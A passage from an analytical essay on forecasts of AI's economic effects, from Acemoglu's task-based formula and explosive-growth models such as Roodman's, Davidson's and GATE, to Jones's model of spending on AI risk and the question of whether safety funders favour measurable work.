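Better measurements could narrow these ranges, and the saving per task is the easiest input to measure. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Acemoglu's estimate with a newer one by Anthropic that uses the same formula, and attributes the whole gap to the assumed saving per task. But Aghion and Bunel disagreed with Acemoglu mainly about the other two inputs, so economists cannot settle the dispute by measuring the saving per task alone.

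Studies have also measured both time savings and time losses. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19% is a poor guide to AI's current effect. The mistaken belief is the more lasting result, because it gives a reason to distrust any estimate based on asking workers or companies how much time they saved.

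An accurate measurement of speed may still be the wrong number for the formula. *AI Economics* gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings, reviews and court dates. If drafting takes a fifth of her week, she saves a tenth of her time. The economy gains that tenth only if she spends it on something useful, such as another client's case. The customer service experiment avoids part of this problem because it measured workers in a real business, where the next customer was usually waiting, but few jobs are organised that way. It also found no improvement among the best fifth of workers, so the average depends on who does the job as well as on the technology.

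Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer, because the inputs are related. Suppose AI halves the cost of half the exposed tasks and does nothing for the others, and companies buy it only for the first half. The average saving is 25%, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5% across all exposed tasks, when the true saving is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Companies choose the tasks where AI saves most, so an average over every exposed task would understate the gain. But researchers also tend to test AI where it is likely to do well, which would overstate the gain, as in Acemoglu's point about easy tasks, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

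### What the formula leaves out

Even if every input were correct, the formula would miss some of AI's possible effects because it only adds up savings on tasks that people already do. A task nobody does yet has no share of GDP to multiply. In 1985, a calculation of this kind would have valued website design at zero. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could matter more than savings on old ones, and that they are the main hope for higher wages. He left out useful new tasks because he saw little sign that AI research was aimed at creating them.

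He did try to count harmful ones, such as deepfakes and addictive apps, though he called the attempt very speculative. A study of Instagram and TikTok implied that about $53 of monthly revenue per user comes with a $19 loss of welfare. If AI raised GDP by 2% entirely through activities like these, people would be worse off by the equivalent of 2% × 19 ÷ 53, or about 0.72%. An accurate GDP forecast can therefore still mislead readers about whether AI is doing any good.

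AI's effect on research is the omission that matters most to people who expect AI to transform the economy. Savings on existing tasks raise output once, and growth returns to its old rate when every company has adopted the technology. If AI also helps people find new ideas, it could raise the growth rate permanently, and in some models growth keeps accelerating. Acemoglu left this out because he thought large scientific advances from AI were unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he claimed to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects and then removed the most important ones, some of them in a single sentence. This is a fair criticism of the paper's title and much of its publicity, but less so of the calculation, since Acemoglu listed what he was leaving out and limited his forecast to a decade.

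Aghion and Bunel left research out of their calculation too, and said that their estimate was a lower bound in that respect. They also said that they had left out weak competition, which would lower the estimate. Computers and the internet raised American productivity growth for about ten years before it fell back. One explanation is that a few companies, such as Google and Amazon, grew so dominant that they discouraged new competitors. The same companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI requires, so competition could be weak from the start. Laws could also change the estimate. If a government required a doctor to check every diagnosis made by AI, the profitable share would fall, but the formula can't be used to predict whether a government will do that.

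The theorem is also accurate only for small changes. Suppose AI cut the cost of the tasks in Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy by 90%. The formula would give a gain of about 4.1%. But if people kept spending the same share of their income on those tasks, and so bought far more of them, the gain would be about 11%. The error is negligible for the 14.4% saving in Acemoglu's estimate, but not for very large savings.

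### Incredible certitude

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has spent much of his career criticising exact predictions that depend on weak assumptions. In *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, Manski (2011) classified the ways analysts claim too much. "Wishful extrapolation" means applying a finding to a case where nobody has good reason to think it holds. "Duelling certitudes" are exact predictions that contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions. "Media overreach" is the exaggeration that reporters add.

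Manski was writing about the predicted effects of government policies, but the AI forecasts contain examples of each. Acemoglu extrapolated the 23% from computer vision to writing, programming and everything else, although he said that this was "not an innocuous step" and that he had no better source. Readers who saw only his 0.66% and Goldman Sachs's 7% had two duelling numbers for different quantities, with no indication of how much either could change.

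The two significant digits did little harm. The first version of Acemoglu's paper, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted to its many readers, gave 0.71% instead of 0.66%. That difference is consistent with lowering labour's share from 57% to about 53%, and nobody would make a different decision because of it. The words "no more than", which came before the number in both versions, were a bigger mistake. Acemoglu wrote in the body of the paper that it was "impossible to have accurate estimates" of his inputs, and a product of uncertain inputs cannot be an upper bound unless each input is one. Two of his were averages or borrowed central estimates. He therefore claimed more in the abstract than his calculation could support, although he was candid about its weaknesses in the paper.

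Manski recommends reporting intervals instead of point predictions, so that readers can see how much of a precise answer comes from strong assumptions. Aghion and Bunel do this with their range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. In a $30 trillion economy, that would mean between about $200 billion and $3.7 trillion of extra annual output after ten years. A finance minister may find so wide a range hard to use, but it would at least discourage borrowing against the top of it. The true effect could still fall outside the range, which leaves out new tasks and faster research. Each end also requires every input to be extreme in the same direction.

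The formula's openness is an advantage, because anyone can rework it on a pocket calculator. Aghion and Bunel changed only three numbers to show that respectable sources support an answer ten times higher. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* was also open, but finding its main fault took someone willing to run and analyse the code. A reader who disputes Acemoglu's 0.66% has to say which of the four inputs is wrong, which somebody can usually investigate. Readers can't do this when a newspaper prints only the result.

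### A survey of economists and others

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the extinction tournament, also surveyed people about AI's economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it questioned 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Open Philanthropy funded the work. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* for five groups, splitting the AI experts into company employees and policy researchers.

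The median forecast for annual American GDP growth was 2.5% in all five groups. Government agencies and private firms typically forecast 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Half a point more growth each year would make the economy about 5% larger after a decade. That is far more than Acemoglu's estimate and close to the result of Aghion and Bunel's formula, but the respondents were forecasting total growth, not only AI's contribution.

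Respondents may have disagreed even though the medians were identical. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, so people may agree that AI will become much more capable but disagree about its effect on the economy. The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks, and they expected much faster growth if it happened. A single growth figure can hide that possibility. Suppose growth would be 2.4% without rapid progress and 5% with it. Average growth would be 0.86 × 2.4 + 0.14 × 5, or about 2.8%, but a forecaster asked for the most likely outcome would say 2.4%.

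Some of these forecasts will be easier to check against growth statistics than others. An extra 1.24 percentage points a year would be hard to miss, but an extra 0.06 would not show up, because statisticians routinely revise growth figures by more than that. Agencies also publish exact estimates of the state of the economy without saying how uncertain they are, as Manski complains. If growth reaches 2.5%, economists will still have to work out how much of the increase came from AI and how much from investment, immigration or luck.

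## Models of explosive economic growth

Acemoglu's formula adds up cost savings on tasks that people already do, so it can only give a one-off rise in output. Other economists build models in which AI also does research and the extra output pays for more AI. Some of these models give world growth above 30% a year, ten times the usual rate, and some give a date on which output becomes infinite. Hardly anyone takes the infinite output literally, so readers have to decide which of a model's other results to believe.

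### Why growth can accelerate

Roodman (2020) explains the mechanism with a toy economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation reinvests its output, and every input grows by the amount produced. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

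| Generation | Output if technology stays fixed | Output if technology grows too |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,764 |

With fixed technology, the economy doubles every generation, which is steady exponential growth. When technology grows too, output rises fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold.

Both columns assume that the workforce grows with output. That was roughly true for most of history, when a more productive world fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. It stopped being true when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Robert Solow's model, a standard one since the 1950s, takes the growth of the workforce and of technology as given, and economic growth settles to a constant rate. AI could restore the old loop, because companies can use their profits to buy more chips. If AI can do everything that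 workers and researchers do, more chips amount to more workers.

Two short equations show when this makes growth accelerate. The first comes from a 1995 model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of technology = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that measures how productive they are. The exponent λ is 1 or less, because two researchers may duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find. In that case, growth slows as A rises if the number of researchers stays the same. If the number grows by 1% a year, growth in technology settles at λ ÷ β per cent a year.

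Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A stand for how efficiently its software uses chips. The amount of research labour is then the computing power C multiplied by A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of technology = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ − β is 0.5, a fourfold gain in software efficiency doubles the growth rate, and if it is −0.5, the same gain halves it. Whether the model forecasts explosive growth or a slowdown therefore depends on which exponent is larger, and neither is easy to measure.

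The outcome also depends on how easily one task can stand in for another. An architect's office with free and unlimited drawings would still need someone to lay the bricks. Economists call this kind of bottleneck a Baumol effect and describe it with a substitution parameter, ρ, which is further below zero the more the tasks depend on each other. As a simplified illustration, suppose AI does some share of tasks in unlimited quantities, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks. Ignoring capital, output can rise no higher than these multiples of its starting level:

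| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 32 times |

Unlimited AI in half the economy gives a large gain but not endless growth. For growth to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over new tasks, and modellers have to assume how quickly that will happen.

### Infinite output in 2047

Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, looked for the pattern in estimates of world output that he assembled for 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, output rose from $1.6 billion, or about $400 a year for each of perhaps four million people, to $73.6 trillion. He then fitted a model in which growth can speed up as the economy gets larger, with random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death.

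When Roodman simulated the future from 2019, the median path reached infinite output in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the fitted model, the chance that output would never explode was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. These are among the most exact numbers in the debate about AI and growth, and they look like likely examples of false precision. The 16-year margin covers the randomness of history and the imprecision in four fitted parameters. It does not cover doubt about whether the model has the right structure, as Roodman notes in a footnote.

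He also tested that structure by fitting the model to the data up to 1700, checking how surprising the output of 1820 would be, and repeating the exercise for other dates. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, so the industrial revolution was a bigger break than the model allows. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

The problem since 1990 is that the world economy has grown more slowly than his curve implies. The curve reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, about 61 times as much, which implies that output is proportional to the number of years left raised to the power of −1.8. In 2026, with 21 years left, the world economy should therefore be growing by about 9% a year, but it has been growing by about 3%.

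Similar forecasts have failed before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman took the projection of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that his model stops being accurate at some point because a factor it neglects starts to matter, not as a forecast to believe. One such factor is the time people need to adopt inventions, and these delays are enough to prevent output from becoming infinite. Another is natural resources. When he added resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion was followed by a collapse.

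He concluded that if the long pattern continues, another economic explosion is likely, most plausibly through AI. He also concluded that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, so output might soar or crash. The history supports these conclusions much better than it supports any date for an explosion. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, presents the model as a test of the more conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

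### Davidson's two reports

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, asked how likely growth was to exceed 30% a year by 2100, a rate that would double the world economy every two to three years. The foundation wanted to know because the likely arrival date of transformative AI helped it choose between causes. Cotra's draft had described such AI in terms of growth at about that rate.

Davidson began with Roodman's model, which he found gave an even chance of 30% growth by 2043. His own report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), addresses the objection that income per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. He argued that economic theory can explain both this steady growth and the earlier acceleration if it accounts for the fall in birth rates. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output led to more people and therefore more ideas.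 The theory predicts steady growth once more output no longer leads to more people. With AI that can replace workers, more output would again lead to more labour.

Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that it will happen. Open Philanthropy published reviewers' comments on the report, and Davidson told readers that the appendix on objections was probably the best one to read.

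His 2023 report estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He put the chance of this taking less than a year at about one in four, less than three years at about one in two, and less than ten years at about four in five. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes his model. The model takes the computing power needed for full automation from Cotra's biological anchors, and adds an estimate of how much less would be enough for 20%. In the model, progress in chip design and software research speeds up as AI automates more of the tasks involved.

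Davidson's best-remembered result is a one-in-two chance of less than three years, but it depends heavily on the size of that gap in computing power. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a thousandfold gap takes three years to cross and a millionfold gap takes six, without any help from AI. Nobody has observed an economy at 20% automation of this kind, so Davidson had to estimate the gap from indirect evidence. His wide range fairly reflects that uncertainty.

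### A model with more than forty parameters

Epoch AI built on these reports in *GATE* (2025), a model released with an interactive website. In the model, spending on chips and research increases the supply of computing power and the efficiency with which AI uses it. This lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and some of that output pays for more AI. Users can change the computing power needed for full automation, the returns to research, the cost of expanding chip production quickly, the value of ρ and many other inputs, or choose ready-made sets of low, middle and high values.

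The model's main results are growth at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, and investment in computing power of more than 10% of world output. With the default inputs, growth reaches 23% a year in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call that figure "extremely unlikely", although both worked on the model.

Epoch AI wrote three optional additions to its model to test what could slow growth. They account for companies that can't capture all the benefits of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and workers who can't change jobs. In the default version, growth can pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. With all three additions switched on, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40%, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and it becomes explosive near full automation. Even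 with much more severe bottlenecks between tasks, there was still a large acceleration in the first five years in most cases.

Potlogea and Ho concluded that explosive growth is easier to get than they had expected, and that people who call it either almost impossible or almost certain are overconfident. Their tests, such as changing ρ or adding cautious investors, are useful, but every version keeps two assumptions that sceptics would dispute. One is that enough computing power and better algorithms will eventually automate any task. The other is that software can replace human labour completely, without robots or other equipment.

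They also point out that people criticise GATE from both directions. But critics on both sides can be right about separate faults, and the errors need not cancel out. Some AI researchers think the model is too conservative because it leaves out AI's effect on research in the rest of the economy. According to the *GATE* paper, adding this effect would often make growth so explosive that the method used to solve the model would no longer work, so Epoch AI left it out partly to keep the calculation manageable.

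The model fails most clearly on current AI investment, which investors can already observe. It implies that the best level for 2025 was $25 trillion, or about a quarter of world output. The largest project that Potlogea and Ho mention, OpenAI's Stargate, was a $500 billion commitment. The changes for research benefits and investor uncertainty lower the model's figure only to 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but admit that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because investing that much would have required the world to immediately stop a good part of its other spending.

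GATE also leaves out most institutions. A single benevolent planner divides up the world's resources to maximise people's consumption over time. The model has no competing companies, prices, wages or monopoly power, and no laws that might reserve work for human judges or doctors. Users can impose a cap on training runs or a tax on chips, but they can't use the model to estimate how likely a government is to do so.

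Epoch AI warned readers about nearly all of this. In its launch post, it recommended reading the results as a description of tendencies, and in its documentation it states that they are not its forecasts. Epoch AI also warns there that the program may fail to find the right solution for some settings, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see if a strange result persists. It later said that some of the additions made the simulation "especially unstable".

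These warnings protect a careful user from false precision, but they also weaken the usual defence of explicit models, which is that a reader can see which assumption the conclusion depends on. The model has more than forty inputs and only a computer can solve it, so few readers could do this alone. Potlogea and Ho had to run the experiments to find out that ρ mattered less than they had thought.

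### From a probability of extinction to a share of GDP

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation appears above, has used a much smaller model to work out what governments should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. The starting point of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, is the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

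1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person.

American GDP per person is about $85,000, so this amount is more than a year's income. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, that is roughly 6% to 12% of income a year until then. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. He doesn't claim that the response to Covid was the right size.

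The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely, which money may not be able to do. In his main case, Jones therefore assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The danger comes once, after ten years. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until then, even if nobody cares about future generations.

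The result is sensitive to the probability. The values below come from solving his equation with the estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament and the 2023 debates, with everything else unchanged.

| Risk of extinction | Where the number comes from | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Median sceptic, 2023 | 0 |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, 2022 | 5 |
| 1% | Jones's main case | 16 |
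| 3% | Median AI expert, 2022 | 27 |

In the model, the best spending is zero if the risk is below about 0.24%. A government that used it would need to know whether the risk was nearer to one in a thousand or one in two hundred, and people are particularly bad at telling such small probabilities apart. The forecasters were also estimating the risk up to 2100, while Jones uses the risk over ten years. (The sceptics' figure also included a lasting collapse.) If the experts' 3% were spread evenly over the rest of the century, the risk would be about 0.38% a decade, and the best spending would drop from 27% of GDP to 5%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would become 0.05% a decade, and the best spending would be zero.

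Jones dealt with his uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk, for example, could be anything from 0% to 2%, with every value equally likely. Optimal safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33.1% of the runs. When he let the risk go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. The averages therefore depend on the ranges he picked. He had some basis for the range of risks, though not the kind of data insurers use, and even less basis for estimating how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes.

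These models also apply the value of life to risks much larger than those used to estimate it. Economists mostly infer it from the extra pay people want for slightly more dangerous jobs, or from how much they will pay for slightly safer products. A person who would accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk, since many people don't have $100,000.

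In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly how much to spend, but that it was far more than current spending. He suggested at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In about 65% of his simulations, the best policy was to spend at least that much. This is a sensible use of the model because a reader only has to accept that the risk is not tiny and that the money would do some good.

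A small model also makes disagreement easier to locate. In Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile only if

share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove × years available × value of the avoidable risk in years of income

comes to more than 1. His main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. A sceptic who thinks that safety research is a fifth as effective gets 0.6, and should spend nothing. This person can accept Jones's probability of extinction and his value of life and still reject his conclusion. A debate about p(doom) alone would miss the point on which they differ.

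### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Recent work has concentrated on AI research, where the feedback should appear first. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation advances quickly enough, so the result again depends heavily on the assumed speed of automation.

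A date such as "within six years" also depends on the form of the equation. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that when the growth rate is proportional to a power of A, as is usual, fast growth can only be exponential or reach infinity on a definite date. If the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, the growth rate keeps rising but A never reaches infinity.

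The two shapes can be hard to tell apart in practice. A growth rate of A^0.1 leads to infinity in finite time and a growth rate of ln A does not, yet ln A is the faster rate for values of A between about 3 and 3,400 trillion. A model's infinity is therefore a poor guide to how fast growth would be over the range that people will live through.

Ord also emphasises the time each round takes, from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. Capability can't become infinite by a given date unless this time shrinks towards zero. Suppose each round takes three months, and capability doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second, rises eightfold in the third and so on. After two years it has risen by a factor of about 69 billion, which is still finite. Training runs and experiments take time, so Ord thinks growth to infinity is somewhat less likely than the economists' models suggest.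 He still thinks that an acceleration could be extremely dangerous without becoming infinite.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether the feedback is strong enough already. They ask how much faster improvements would arrive if AI algorithms became 1% more efficient, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed. If the answer is more than 1%, progress can accelerate by itself. Better algorithms have a direct effect, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, and an indirect effect, because they produce more capable AI that helps with research. For instance, if the direct effect were 0.3% and the indirect effect 0.4%, the total would be 0.7% and the acceleration would die out. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, the indirect effect would rise to 0.8% and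 the total to 1.1%, so the acceleration would sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues express this threshold in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. Progress would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising. A ten-point increase would multiply research productivity by about 2.4 at 9% per point and by about 4 at 15%.

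The 9% comes from reports of how much AI has helped engineers. Such reports call for caution, because programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore not a reliable safety margin.

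The paper also lists what could weaken the loop even if the figure passed 15%. AI might speed up some parts of research while people remained necessary for others, and laboratories might run short of data or of chips for experiments. AI could become very good at improving its own test results without becoming much more useful elsewhere, which would have little effect on the economy. Governments could slow its use. But Cunningham and colleagues have at least given the dispute a measurable quantity. They ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research budgets between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

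### The same argument about climate models

Climate economists have had a similar dispute. They use integrated assessment models, the same family as GATE, to link emissions to temperature and temperature to lost output. They usually use the models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2013 Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that these models were close to useless for policy and created an illusion of knowledge and precision.

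Pindyck had three main complaints. First, the modeller chooses the discount rate, which sets how much future harm counts today and has a huge effect on the results. At 1% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $370 today, but at 5% it counts as less than $8. Second, the equation linking temperature to economic damage had almost no theory or data behind it, especially for large amounts of warming. Third, the models gave little information about the possibility of catastrophe, which he thought was the main reason to act.

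In AI growth models, the speed of automation poses much the same problem as the damage equation, because modellers most need to know it under conditions no one has observed. Jones is less open to the third complaint because his subject is catastrophe, but he has to assume its probability.

Other climate economists accepted much of the criticism but rejected its conclusion. John Weyant of Stanford University defended the models as a way to work out what follows from a set of assumptions and to compare policies. Epoch AI makes a similar claim for GATE. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, who had both served in the American government, argued that officials writing regulations need some figure for the harm from carbon, and that the answer to weak models was to improve them.

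In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency used newer evidence on damage and a lower discount rate to estimate the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. The government's previous central figure was about $50. Supporters of the climate-economy models can cite the change as evidence that the models could take in new findings, as defenders had promised, while critics can point out that the government had used a much lower number for years.

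The defence is weaker for models of explosive growth. Climate modellers can check the link between carbon dioxide and temperature against physics and a long record, and they have some data on how hot years affect harvests and output. Nobody has a record of an economy in which AI replaced researchers. But evidence about AI should arrive much sooner, because the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues describe, if it exists, would show up in laboratories within a few years.

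Pindyck proposed dropping the complicated models and asking experts directly how likely the worst outcomes were. He did this in a later survey and found costs of $200 a tonne or more, with large differences between experts. Trimming the extreme answers and keeping only the most confident experts lowered the figure to between $80 and $100. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute has already asked experts and superforecasters how likely the worst outcomes are, and their answers were 3% and 0.38% respectively.

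## Whether funders favour what can be measured

Philanthropists paid for most of the models, surveys and tournaments discussed so far. The charge of measurability bias is that a preference for numbers also shapes the rest of their giving. This is too vague to refute, because critics can always find a funder who likes numbers. A testable version is that when a funder thinks two subjects equally important, it gives more money to the one that yields numbers. Equal grants would be evidence against this, and larger grants to the subject without numbers would be stronger evidence.

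A large grant for counting chips is not enough to show that a funder favours what can be measured. That would also require knowing how important the funder thinks chips are, and how much it gives to subjects it considers equally important but cannot measure.

### A complaint from 1974

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the complaint its best-known form in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). He said that physicists can usually measure whatever their theories identify as important, but that people in the social sciences often treat something as important because it "happens to be accessible to measurement".

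Hayek's example was unemployment. Economists had good statistics on total spending and total employment, which tended to rise together, and many concluded that governments could keep everyone in work by keeping spending high. Hayek believed that unemployment came from a mismatch between the goods people wanted and the industries they worked in, which arose when prices and wages were out of line. Nobody could measure this mismatch because nobody knew what the right prices would have been, so a false theory could have better scientific evidence than a true one.

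Hayek's example is weaker than the principle it illustrates. The fact that economists cannot measure his explanation doesn't make it right, and a wrong theory without numbers is harder to expose. He said he preferred true but imperfect knowledge to a pretence of exact knowledge, but people usually have to choose a theory before they know which one is true. He still valued mathematics, because equations can describe the general pattern of a market even when nobody knows the values to put into them. Epoch AI similarly told users of its GATE growth model to read the results as tendencies.

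In his *Banquet speech* (1974), Hayek said he would have advised against creating the economics prize, partly because he feared it would exaggerate swings of scientific fashion, as he believed some of the major scientific foundations did. A foundation can do this most easily when it has few rivals. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies partly on guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety grants at $400 million, nearly three quarters of the total for the funders it lists.

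Later critics raised similar worries about the research that these funders support. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, argued that the field's dominant approach depends on an unrepresentative moral outlook and neglects what other fields know about assessing risk. They wanted the field to become more diverse and its policy recommendations more democratic. Their critique is only partly about measurability bias, since a funder could address some of it by measuring risks better.

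*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, lists forecasting, online community-building, research papers and prize competitions as four ways in which the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas. The FTX Future Fund's essay prizes combined forecasting with a prize competition by rewarding people for moving a forecast. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed did related research, argued that outsiders have to understand how the community mixes moral convictions with claims to knowledge before they can evaluate those claims. This kind of criticism helps to explain why forecasts influence funders, but it doesn't show that quantified subjects get more money.

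### What funders spend on counting

Epoch AI would clearly benefit if funders favoured what can be measured, because it tracks the computing power, cost and performance of AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists donations of $70,000 or more, Coefficient Giving has made it nine grants since June 2022, worth $47.8 million. The October 2026 grant was for $22.7 million, more than eleven times the first. The other listed donations with a stated sum come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the stated total.

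Only part of this funding from Coefficient Giving pays for counting chips. A $2.7 million grant in March 2026 was for a public tracker of data centres, but most of the funding was general support for an organisation that also designs tests of AI systems and studies their economic effects. The grants therefore show that Coefficient Giving values data about AI, but not that it values data about computing power more than other data.

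The foundation's 2024 grants for technical safety research fit the hypothesis better. An outsider who sorted the published grants, mostly by title, found that they totalled $28 million and that 68% of this went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Spending on all other technical safety work had fallen by about 80% since 2022. A member of the foundation's staff replied that the published list was incomplete. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger put the 2024 total at $46 million. If the two totals cover the same kind of work, evaluations received between 41% and 80% of the money, depending on how much of the missing funding went to them.

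The staff member agreed that tests do not make AI safer by themselves, but argued that they can make people more willing to pay for safeguards by showing them what an AI system can do and how fast systems are improving. On this view, the foundation paid for tests because of their likely effect on companies and governments. The outsider suspected that the money would buy an excellent understanding of how dangerous AI emerges without stopping anyone from building it.

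A simpler reason for the high share is that the foundation had invited applications for benchmark projects and received many. In early 2025 it invited proposals on several other research directions, and its technical safety grants rose to $157 million that year. These shares therefore depend heavily on what a funder asks for, and a single year is a poor guide to its lasting preferences.

The same foundation has also given forecasting substantial funding. It paid for several of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects and ran a separate Forecasting Fund, which supported prediction platforms, tournaments and research on forecasting methods.

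These sums are a small share of the foundation's AI safety budget. Epoch AI's grants in 2025 were $8.6 million, about 2% of the $400 million reported in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Its grants so far in 2026 are $26.1 million, or 2.6% of the $1 billion forecast in the digest for Coefficient Giving's spending this year. A funder that cared mainly about numbers would presumably spend more on producing them. But a forecast that cost little can redirect a great deal of money. In a 2024 discussion of whether forecasting deserved grants, one participant guessed that work on AI timelines had shifted more altruistic money than any other research, though nobody has measured this.

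### Money for institutions

The hypothesis also predicts that work on laws, governments and public understanding will be underfunded. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a survey of events and grants from 2005 to June 2026, gives the fullest public breakdown by subject. It found about $764 million in grants with a published sum and a named purpose. The largest category, at $326 million, was "field-building" (training people and supporting new organisations), which includes some large government programmes. Grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million.

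By 2023, governance was therefore getting about three quarters as much funding as technical work, which is hard to reconcile with a strong bias against work that cannot be measured. Governance funding also arrived before much of the research, whereas interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, attracted far more papers than one would expect from its roughly $1 million in grants. Interpretability researchers routinely produce measurements, so one might have expected a funder drawn to numbers to give the field more.

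The survey covers only grants with published details, and it covers recent years much more thoroughly than early ones. A general grant to a laboratory that studies interpretability may also appear under another heading.

The foundation's largest early grant for governance was $55 million over five years from 2019 to found CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn later worked. That is more than it has given Epoch AI in all nine grants combined. The comparison is imperfect because CSET also does a good deal of data analysis.

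The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists new funding to help society adapt to AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme on AI and human wellbeing, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page records two smaller grants for international meetings of scientists.

| Funder | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
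| Open Philanthropy | $55 million over five years from 2019 | Founding CSET |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, public understanding, community projects and economic opportunity |
| Coefficient Giving | $10 million to $30 million, planned in 2026 | Research and policy on AI, health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries |
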